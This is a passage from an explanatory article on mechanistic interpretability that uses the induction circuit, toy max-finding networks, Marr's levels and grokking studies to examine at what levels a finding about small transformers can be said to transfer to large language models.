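# Levels at which a mechanistic finding can transfer from small to large neural networks

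## Small-network findings and three kinds of evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities a neural network computes to produce its outputs, in what order, and with which of its parts. Training produces these computations without an engineer specifying them, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. They often begin with a toy model, a network small enough, on a task simple enough, that they can study its workings almost completely. This gives them a mechanistic finding, which is a claim about how the inside of a network produces a behaviour. They often then claim that some large language model produces the behaviour in the same way. The finding transfers if it is also true, in a stated respect, of the large model.

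A claim that a finding transfers can be no clearer than the finding itself, so it helps to examine one finding in detail, along with the experiments behind it. The induction circuit is a good example because researchers understand it in very small networks about as well as they understand anything in the field. It enables a transformer to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text.

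### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a rule for one layer that amounts to this:

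new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. What one part writes stays available to later parts unless one of them cancels it.

Only attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They expand the position's vector, typically fourfold, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and reduce the result to the original length. After the last layer, an unembedding table converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

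The induction circuit consists entirely of attention heads, each of which has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. At the position that receives information (the destination), the head multiplies the residual vector x by Q to get a query. At each position it might draw on (a source), it multiplies the residual vector y by K to get a key. The dot product of query and key, Qx · Ky, is the attention score. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the source vectors, multiplies it by V and then O, and adds the result to the destination's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these steps form two separable operations. Q and K determine where information comes from, while V and O determine what information the head moves and how it affects the destination.

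Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets. They make up the tables and matrices just described and are the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, such as residual vectors and attention scores.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. A typical model had 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, and therefore a 768-dimensional residual stream. In the two-layer models, they found heads that complete repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, these heads raise the predicted probability of B.

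Take the surname "Dursley". The tokenizer in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the model has the following six tokens and must predict the seventh:

Mr | D | urs | ley | Mrs | D

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At position 3 it fetches "D" and writes a copy into the residual stream. The vector there now holds two things in separate subspaces: its own token, "urs", and the token that came before it, "D". The same happens everywhere else, so position 4 now carries a copy of "urs" and position 6 a copy of "Mrs".
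2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 6 forms its query from the current token, "D". It forms its keys from the copies that the previous-token head wrote. Only position 3 carries a copy of "D", so position 3 gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head takes position 3's own token, "urs", carries it to position 6 and raises its logit. The model predicts "urs".

The mechanism depends on the shifted keys in the second step. The head finds a position whose preceding token matches the current one, then copies the token at that position. It needs the first layer because a single head computes its score from the source and destination tokens alone, so the score can't reflect what came before the source unless an earlier head has added that information. One-layer models therefore never develop induction heads. Elhage and colleagues found cruder copying in them, by heads that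 repeat an earlier token only where the general statistics of language make it plausible.

The induction rule needs no such statistics. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The statistics of English don't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended from each token to the one that followed its earlier copy. When a token has no earlier copy, the head attends to the first position of the text and contributes almost nothing.

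Researchers call a structure like this a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on a task. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the same pair of heads in a two-layer model trained on synthetic data. This pair is the minimal version, and the original model was slightly more complicated. Elhage and colleagues first reported that its induction heads used a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in their software and reported that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head remained as important as before.

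### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The experimenter runs the network on many texts, saves the activation vectors at some layer, labels each vector with the quantity, and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the vector by one matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on texts that were not used to train it.

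For the induction circuit, the natural label is the previous token. Before the first layer, the vector at position 3 of the example holds only "urs", so a probe could only guess from the tokens that usually precede "urs". After the first layer, the vector should also hold the copy of "D", and accuracy should jump. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) applies probes of this type to two much bigger networks, Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. It fits a separate linear probe for each layer and each offset (the token before, the token after, and so on). Each probe must pick the right token from the model's whole vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b and 128,000 in Llama-3-8b. The resulting accuracies show how well a probe can recover a neighbouring token at each layer.

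### Changing activations during a run

In a causal intervention the experimenter changes some activations while the network is running and observes the change in output. The bluntest form is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They wanted to know how much each head contributes to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from, which they measured by comparing its error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In small attention-only models almost all of that improvement came from the induction heads. Ablating most of the other heads actually increased it. (Whether induction heads also explain in-context learning in large models is a separate and harder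 question.)

Ablation can be done in different ways, and the choice affects which heads appear to matter. The main results of Olsson and colleagues come from a variant that removes a head's contribution to later heads' outputs but leaves later attention patterns unchanged. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by shaping a later attention pattern, so this variant would make it seem to have almost no effect, while a full ablation would reveal its contribution.

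Patching is more selective. The experimenter replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run and measures how much the output changes, for example in the logit of "urs". Suppose a second text reads "Mr P urs ley Mrs D", with "P" in place of the first "D". The experimenter inserts the previous-token head's output at position 3 of this second text into the run on the first. Position 3 still holds "urs", but the copy of the previous token stored there is now "P". If the account of the circuit is right, the induction head loses its match and the logit of "urs" falls. The opposite swap should create a match in the second text, which otherwise has none. Path patching changes only a single connection between two components, so every other component still receives the original activation.

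Replacement values can also come from the hypothesis itself. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group found induction circuits in its own two-layer attention-only models and replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage caused by deleting the head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the successor of an exact match, otherwise to the first token) avoided about 65%, and letting the rule match on two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10%. The textbook description of the previous-token head is therefore almost perfect for those models, but the description of the induction head misses about 35% of its effect, or about a quarter with the extended rule.

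### Reading the weights

Weight-level analysis derives what a network computes from its learned parameters and doesn't require running the network on any text. If E is the embedding table and U is the unembedding table, the product U·O·V·E gives a head's direct effect on the logits when it attends to a token. This product is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is how much attending to one token raises the score of another. In a head that copies, the large positive numbers should lie on the diagonal, where each token raises its own score.

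With a vocabulary of about 50,000 the table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarised it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue here means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of those same tokens; in a random matrix, positive and negative ones are about equally common. They treated the matching step the same way. Using the subscripts 1 and 2 for the previous-token head and the induction head, the relevant table is

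(Q₂E)ᵀ (K₂O₁V₁E)

and its entries give the attention score between the current token and the token that precedes the source. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables, as a head that matches and then copies should.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a still smaller network, whose tables fit on a page. It has two layers with one head each, 32 tokens and 32 positions. In the first layer's position-by-position table, the large entries lie one step off the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the large entries link each token to the copy of the same token that the first head fetched. In the output table, they link whatever the second head fetched to the matching prediction. These tables cover every possible input, so together they describe the model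 completely. Muşat and colleagues then simplified the architecture until three numbers, one for each step, were enough to specify the induction head. Training only those three numbers gave very similar dynamics to training all the weights.

### Why small, and how large is large

Researchers study small networks because they can be analyzed this completely. With its attention weights held fixed, an attention-only model is linear, so it expands into a sum of separate paths from an input token to an output score, which researchers can examine one at a time. The nonlinear functions in MLP layers prevent this full expansion, and those layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Depth adds to the difficulty, since the number of pairs of heads that might work together grows with the square of the number of layers. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to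 ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger takes about twenty times as much compute to test. They ran no ablations on their largest models. Studying a small network supplies a hypothesis precise enough to look for elsewhere, and Elhage and colleagues chose theirs in the hope of finding simple patterns that recur in larger ones.

"Small" in this literature usually means a handful of layers. The two-layer model with 768 dimensions has about 4.7 million weights outside its embedding tables, and the model of Muşat and colleagues has two heads in total. "Large" is used more loosely. Olsson and colleagues called models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters "full-scale". In most published replications, the large network is a model whose weights anyone can download, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The two Llama models above,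 at 7 and 8 billion, are typical.

The strongest models of late 2026 are well above that range. Mistral's Large 4, released with open weights in October, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. That is 40 times the top of the usual range and 2,800 times the bottom.

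Total parameter count can exaggerate the gap between small and large models, because some very large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes one with about 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 13 billion are active for any one token. But researchers worked out the induction circuit in plain transformers, and a mixture of experts has a different architecture, so a finding has to hold across a change in architecture as well as size.

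The other obstacle is access to a model's internals, which probing, patching and weight-level analysis all require. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, with open models about four months behind on average. Only the companies that built the top four can grant access to their internals.

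## Four different things that can transfer

Even with full access to a large model's internals, a researcher still has to decide what to look for. Sean Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. Someone studies Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million parameters, and finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. Nobody should expect heads 1 and 2 to do this in another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If the researcher retrained Pythia-14m from different random weights, other heads might well do the job. So whatever transfers has to be more general than the address of a head. There are four main candidates:

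1. A training-dynamics signature: the large model also has pattern P in its training history. P is a shape in some measured curve, such as a sudden drop in loss (the model's prediction error) after a certain number of tokens.
2. A functional role: the large model also has a part that responds to input I with effect E. The claim leaves open how the part does it.
3. A representational format: the large model also has an encoding of quantity q in form F. The encoding of a number might be a distance along one direction in the space of activations, or an angle on a circle.
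4. An algorithm: the large model also has the intermediate quantities z₁, z₂ and so on, computes each from the input and the earlier ones by a stated operation, and gets its output from them.

The claim that a large model "has induction circuits too" could mean any of the four. It could mean that induction heads appear abruptly during the model's training, or that some head raises the score of whatever token followed an earlier copy of the current one. It could also mean that each position stores the preceding token in a separate subspace from its own token, or that the model fetches each position's preceding token, matches it against the current token, and copies the token at the matching position.

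### Four networks that read a list

The differences are easiest to see in made-up networks, where every detail is known. The networks in this example read a list of digits and output the largest, so that 3, 8, 5 gives 8. A network could do this with a scan, comparing each digit in turn with the largest so far. It could also use a tournament, comparing the digits in pairs and then comparing the winners.

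On 3, 8, 5 the two methods happen to coincide. A tournament of three is one match (3 against 8) followed by a final against the number that sat out, and a scan makes the same two comparisons. A fourth number separates them. On 3, 8, 5, 6 they run as follows:

Scan: max(3, 8) = 8, then max(8, 5) = 8, then max(8, 6) = 8

Tournament: max(3, 8) = 8 and max(5, 6) = 6, then max(8, 6) = 8

The tournament computes the larger of the last two numbers, which the scan never does.

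The networks can also differ in how they encode a digit. One option is the size of a single activation, so that 8 is just the value 8.0. Another is a row of ten activations, one for each digit, with only the activation for 8 switched on. Four networks are enough to show the combinations:

| Network | Output | Steps | Encoding of a digit | Error drops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 | largest digit | scan | size of one activation | 10,000 lists |
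| Scan 2 | largest digit | scan | one of ten switches | 30,000 lists |
| Tournament | largest digit | tournament | size of one activation | 20,000 lists |
| Even counter | how many digits are even | check all digits at once, then add up | one of ten switches | 10,000 lists |

Scan 1 and Tournament do the same job and use the same encoding, but their steps differ. Their answers always agree, so comparing inputs and outputs can't reveal this difference, but an intervention can. If an experimenter changes the 6 that Tournament has computed from the last pair to a 9, Tournament outputs 9. Scan 1 has no such value to change.

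Scan 1 and Scan 2 take the same steps with different encodings. Scan 1 can find the larger of two numbers a and b by arithmetic:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For 3 and 8 the formula gives 3 + 5 = 8, and for 8 and 5 it gives 8 + 0 = 8. Scan 2 has only switches, so it works more like a lookup table. It turns on the output switch for 8 if one input is 8 and the other is 8 or less. Although both networks compute a running maximum, a probe that reads it from Scan 1 would be useless on Scan 2.

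Scan 2 and Tournament share only the job, and Scan 2 and Even counter share only the encoding. Scan 1 and Even counter share only the learning curve: in both, the error stays high for 10,000 lists and then drops sharply. That match could come from the training settings or from luck, though someone who saw only the two curves might well suspect a common mechanism.

### What follows from what

If a large model runs the same algorithm as a small one, each step has the same input and effect in both. Whatever carries out that step in the large model therefore has the matching role. For example, if the large model scans a list for its maximum, some part of it takes the running maximum and the next number and passes on the larger. That part could be a single head, or it could be forty heads that are spread over several layers and might also do other things.

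Sharing a role doesn't imply sharing an algorithm. Scan 1 and Tournament have the same role as wholes, and both are made of comparators that keep the larger of two numbers, but they differ in which comparator feeds which. A researcher who matched the role of every part and what passes between the parts would have established a shared algorithm. In this sense, an algorithm is a set of roles and the connections between them, and a single role is an algorithm with one step.

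Two networks can share an algorithm without sharing a format, as the two scans show, although a very detailed description of the steps can rule some formats out. For example, "Subtract a from b and discard the result if it is negative" makes sense for sizes but not for switches. Even then, the description doesn't determine which direction in the residual stream holds the number. A shared format doesn't imply a shared role or algorithm either, since a network can use the same encoding of digits to find the largest one or to count the even ones.

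The training signature implies none of the other three, as Scan 1 and Even counter show. None of them implies it either, because a network can have an algorithm without any training history. Sun and Toneva (2026) built such networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs a compiler can convert directly into the weights of a transformer. The compiled networks perform known steps and have no learning curve.

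So there is one implication among the four claims, from algorithm to role. This makes them a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves the others unranked. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, rank three tiers of understanding within a model, from lowest to highest: features that stand for concepts, factual connections between those features, and compact circuits that connect the facts through a principle. That full ranking should not be applied to transfer, because finding numbers encoded on a circle in two models does not partly establish that they share an algorithm.

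Finding the circle in both the small and the large network could still be evidence that they share an algorithm. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other algorithms could use a circle, which researchers have to work out case by case.

### Trott's axes and Marr's levels

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) provides the fullest existing scheme for comparing mechanisms across language models. It has five axes of correspondence, modelled on how neuroscientists match cells across brains. On the functional axis, parts of two models correspond if they satisfy the same functional definition. On the developmental axis, they correspond if they emerge at similar points in training, for example after 2 billion tokens. The positional axis compares their layers, by number or relative depth. The relational axis compares how they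 interact with other parts, and the configurational axis compares their geometry in the weights or activations.

The functional axis is the same as the functional role, and the developmental axis is close to the training signature. The configurational axis overlaps with format but is wider, because it includes regions of weight space as well as encodings. Position has no counterpart among the four claims. It is worth recording, but a head's depth is weak evidence of what the head does. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token agree across models much more in when they appear during training than in where they appear in the network. An algorithm does limit position somewhat, since the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head that uses its output.

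The relational axis comes closest to an algorithm. It would distinguish Scan 1 from Tournament, because the comparators form a chain in Scan 1 and a tree in Tournament. But Trott's sample claim for this axis is only that heads with one function sit in the layer immediately after heads with another, without specifying what quantity passes between them. A shared algorithm requires a match on the functional and relational axes together, and on what each connection carries.

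Trott considers the objection that function alone is enough to establish that two circuits are the same. He agrees that it is the minimum, and probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function, but he argues that the other axes add information and confidence. This seems right for deciding whether two circuits do the same job, but matching function can't show whether they take the same steps, even if the circuits also agree in development or position.

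A much older scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires three levels of explanation. His example is a cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because the rules people accept for combining prices, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the items makes no difference, define addition. The middle level covers how the register adds, which is by representing prices in Arabic numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register, though the physical realisation is quite different.

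Marr's top level corresponds roughly to the functional role of a whole system, plus the reason the system has that role. A transfer claim can't include his bottom level, because two networks of different sizes can't have the same weights. The main difference is at the middle level, where Marr puts representation and algorithm together. He had good reason to, because the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation. Multiplication, for example, is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. But he also pointed out that several algorithms are often available for one fixed representation, so a transfer claim has to keep the two apart. The training signature has no place in Marr's scheme, because his levels describe a machine as it runs and leave out how it came to be that way.

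*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and places circuits, such as induction heads, at the lowest level, implementation. For the algorithmic level, it draws mainly on methods from cognitive psychology, such as analysing patterns of error and judgements of similarity. Placing induction heads at the implementation level is reasonable if "induction head" means a particular head in a particular model. It doesn't fit the rule the head implements, which is a step in an algorithm, and only the rule could also be true of another model.

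### One job, many mechanisms

Philosophers call it multiple realisation when quite different mechanisms produce the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the standard example. Many philosophers have held that states with nothing physical in common could all be pain. Scan 1 and Tournament are a small example. Another, for which there are numbers, comes from the nervous system of the lobster.

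A small group of neurons in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with seven synapses and one model cell of each type. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. Of these circuits, 452,516, or 2.2%, fell within the natural range on every measure.

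Those circuits differed widely. Prinz and colleagues show two that have almost the same rhythm even though every conductance they compare (roughly, how easily current flows) differs by a factor of three or more. Most synapses could take any strength in the tested range, but the synapse from the second cell type in the firing order to the third was almost always weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. The rhythm therefore constrained the mechanism, excluding nearly 98% of the combinations, but it still left hundreds of thousands of possibilities.

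These were simulations, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how real circuits are built. Measurements on animals support at least part of the conclusion. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold in the real circuit. Crabs with different parameters maintain the rhythm through large changes in temperature or acidity, but under extreme changes it breaks down, revealing the differences between animals. Interpretability researchers intervene on networks for a similar reason, since a disturbance can reveal differences that are hidden when a network runs normally.

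A large model might therefore reproduce a small model's behaviour by another mechanism. Researchers have already described two different procedures, the Clock and the Pizza, in small networks trained on the same kind of modular addition. It is harder to say how common such cases are. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recent critics doubt that multiple realisation is as widespread as philosophers assumed. Part of the dispute is about the level of detail. Someone who lists the conductances of the lobster circuits would count hundreds of thousands of mechanisms, but most of them may count as one if "a pacemaker inhibits two followers, which then fire in turn" is a detailed enough description.

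### The problem of grain

This raises an objection to the idea of a shared algorithm. If two mechanisms can be the same at one level of detail and different at another, then "the same algorithm" has no meaning until somebody specifies the level, or grain.

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no single definition settles when two computer programs implement the same algorithm. One example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. The usual version uses division. Given 21 and 6, it divides 21 by 6 to get remainder 3, then divides 6 by 3 to get remainder 0, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version is closer to repeated subtraction. It reduces 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, reduces 6 to 3, and stops because the two numbers are equal. Most mathematicians call both versions "the Euclidean algorithm", but subtraction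 takes several steps to do what division does in one, and someone who can subtract but not divide could carry out only the subtraction version.

They also show that small differences add up. Quicksort sorts a list by picking an item, the pivot, moving smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and repeating this on each side. A common variant uses the median of three items as the first pivot. Using five items instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if the number keeps growing, the first pivot ends up as the median of the entire list, and few people would still call that ordinary quicksort. A series of changes can therefore produce a different algorithm even though each change seems to preserve it. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise relation of sameness can match the way people use the phrase "the same algorithm".

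Sun and Toneva prove that any two neural networks that give the same outputs on a task fit at least one common description, the one-step description that goes straight from input to answer. Anyone who is free to choose the level of detail afterwards can therefore say that the two share an algorithm, but "same algorithm" then means no more than "same behaviour". At the opposite extreme, a description that includes every multiplication would fit hardly any network except a copy.

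The best reply is to include the level of detail in the claim by listing the intermediate quantities. "The large model finds the maximum by scanning" becomes "the large model computes the running maximum after each number", and an experimenter can look for those running maxima and swap them between inputs. This is compatible with the view of Blass and colleagues, who reject an all-purpose notion of sameness but expect any useful notion to be tied to a purpose. The one-step description is enough if the purpose is only to know whether a model can find a maximum. Predicting where in the list its errors will fall requires enough detail to tell a scan from a tournament. A scan of four numbers exposes the first number to three comparisons and the last to only one, while a tournament exposes each number to two, so if every comparison carries some risk of error, the two methods will tend to make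 errors in different places.

Sun and Toneva also have experimental evidence that intermediate grains correspond to something real in networks. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Of their six solutions, four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. For each solution, they trained 100 transformers of various sizes to follow its steps. They scored pairs of solutions by how well a linear map could convert the activations of one solution's networks into those of the other's. A score near 1 means that the two solutions can't be distinguished by their activations, and a score near 0 means that they reliably can. Networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the duplicate-finders. The four sorting methods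 are therefore partly alike, as one would expect of algorithms that match at the grain "sort, then check" and differ below it. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same title as the one by Blass and colleagues, likewise proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer.

The score has a weakness as a test of shared algorithms because it depends on the encoding. A linear map can turn Scan 2's ten switches into Scan 1's single size, but no linear map can do the reverse. The two scans might therefore score as different even though they take the same steps.

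A researcher can rescue almost any failed transfer claim by describing the algorithm more coarsely, but the resulting claim may be true and uninformative. Stating the grain doesn't make a weak claim stronger, but it at least lets readers see how much is being claimed. Readers also need to know how much of the behaviour the algorithm accounts for, because language models often use several mechanisms in parallel for one task, as Beckmann and Queloz stress. Sun and Toneva's proof includes an extreme case, a model that runs two circuits side by side and averages their outputs. If a large model did this with Scan 1 and Tournament, it would be true that it scans and that it holds a tournament, but each algorithm would supply only half of its answer.

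## Transfer of a pattern in training

Of the four claims, the claim that small and large models share a pattern in training requires the least knowledge of the large model to check. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher gives every checkpoint the same test, plots the scores against the amount of training, and looks for a recognisable shape such as a sudden jump. If the test uses only the model's outputs, the researcher doesn't need to know anything about the model's internal parts.

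The shape depends on the test. The most common test is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many texts. As Trott points out in *How a model got its weights*, this average combines many things that a model may learn at different times. Researchers therefore also use scores that isolate one ability, and the best-known signature in language models comes from such a score.

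### The induction phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This score was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on geometric average.

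Induction heads appeared in the same window of training. To detect them, Olsson and colleagues gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The loss curve also has a small bump in this window but flattens smoothly everywhere else. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never gained much in-context learning.

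Every model with more than one layer went through this change, so the signature transfers across a wide range of sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports that the ability to continue a repeated sequence emerges early and abruptly, even in smaller models.

The abruptness of the change is harder to judge in the larger models of Olsson and colleagues, which had fewer checkpoints. The small models had 200 checkpoints over 10 billion tokens. The six full-scale models had only 14 or 15 each, and the number of training steps doubled from one to the next. In most of these models, consecutive checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window.

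The coincidence in timing also has several possible explanations. Each model was trained once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so something in those texts might have set off several changes at once. Olsson and colleagues also trained a set of small models on a different dataset, and the change looked the same, which makes this explanation less likely. They raise the more serious possibility that other heads that build on the output of earlier heads, as induction heads do, form in the same window. In a large model, which has many more heads, these others might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

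### Moving the phase change

A better test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning moves with them. Olsson and colleagues did this with a small modification to attention that they call smeared keys. Each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the "Dursley" example, the key at position 3 now mixes "urs" with "D". A head whose query at position 6 matches "D" can therefore attend to position 3 without a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so one layer is enough to form an induction head.

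If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction, as one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

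This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the texts and training settings stayed the same. If either had been the common cause, the improvement would have stayed where it was. The experiment doesn't isolate induction heads, though, because smeared keys would help any head that can use the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues also present these models only at one and two layers, and they rate the result as weak evidence about large models. They have therefore connected the signature to a functional role in small models, but in the 13-billion-parameter model they have shown only that it appears at about the same time as heads that behave like induction heads.

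Another change of architecture shows why behaviour alone is a poor guide to mechanism. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated component for copying from the context. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copy random sequences better than ordinary models do, but they have 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15 on sequences of 128 tokens, a difference that copying accuracy alone would not reveal.

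### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott looked for a signature in one type of component, the attention head that attends to the previous token. He used 36 models from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. There were nine models at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and those nine trained on the same data but started from different random weights (seeds). At 16 checkpoints, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and computed, for every head, the average share of attention that went from a token to the one just before it.

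The highest such value in each model stayed low at first and then rose at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Curves that stay flat, rise once and level off tend to correlate highly, so the shared onset is more informative than the correlations. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

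The layer in which the heads appeared varied more. In the smallest model, it tended to be layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads showed only some tendency to appear in the middle layers.

The timing is consistent with these heads contributing to induction, since induction heads need previous-token heads and appear at a similar point in training. It also fits reports that Trott cites, including one by Tigges and colleagues, that several specialised circuits start to form between about 2 and 10 billion training tokens. But Trott identified his heads by their attention pattern and did not test what they contribute to the output, so he has shown only that the pattern emerges on a similar schedule in models that share an architecture and a dataset.

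### Grokking and progress measures

Grokking is a training pattern that Power and colleagues discovered in 2022 in much smaller networks. These networks learned simple arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. Accuracy on the training sums soon becomes almost perfect, while accuracy on the test sums stays near chance. After many more training steps, test accuracy rises sharply.

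Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits. One memorises the training sums and the other computes sums in general. Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½ · (size of the weights)²

where the second term, weight decay, penalises large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident outputs from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every sum it stores, so on a big enough dataset the general circuit is more efficient. But the network learns the general circuit more slowly. The memorising circuit therefore dominates first, and weight decay later shifts the balance.

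Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account. First, a network that has grokked should lose the ability to generalise if it continues training on a much smaller dataset, because memorising is then more efficient than generalising. Second, near the critical dataset size, where the circuits are about equally efficient, a network can make the delayed jump in test accuracy but stop partway. One of their networks levelled off at 83%.

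Researchers can also watch the general circuit form. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a trained network does modular addition, then used that knowledge to define progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. When they applied these measures to earlier checkpoints, they found that the general circuit grew gradually during the long plateau in test accuracy. Test accuracy jumped only when that circuit dominated and the network was removing what it had memorised.

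A progress measure requires a known mechanism, because the mechanism determines what to measure. Induction heads provide a simple example. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, score each head by multiplying two numbers. The first is the average attention the head pays to the token after an earlier copy. The second comes from the eigenvalues λ of the head's output table, the U·O·V·E product described earlier:

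(sum of all λ) / (sum of all |λ|)

The copying value is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive, as in a head that copies perfectly, and near 0 if positive and negative eigenvalues balance. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the right position but has a copying value of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This score is more informative than copying accuracy because a model could copy well by other means and still have no head with a high score.

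### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Most small networks that grok see the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. A language model in pretraining, the main phase of learning to predict text, usually sees each text about once. It has no fixed set of examples to memorise and no matching test set. Anyone who claims that pretraining involves grokking has to find substitutes for both, and the claims so far differ mainly in which substitutes they use.

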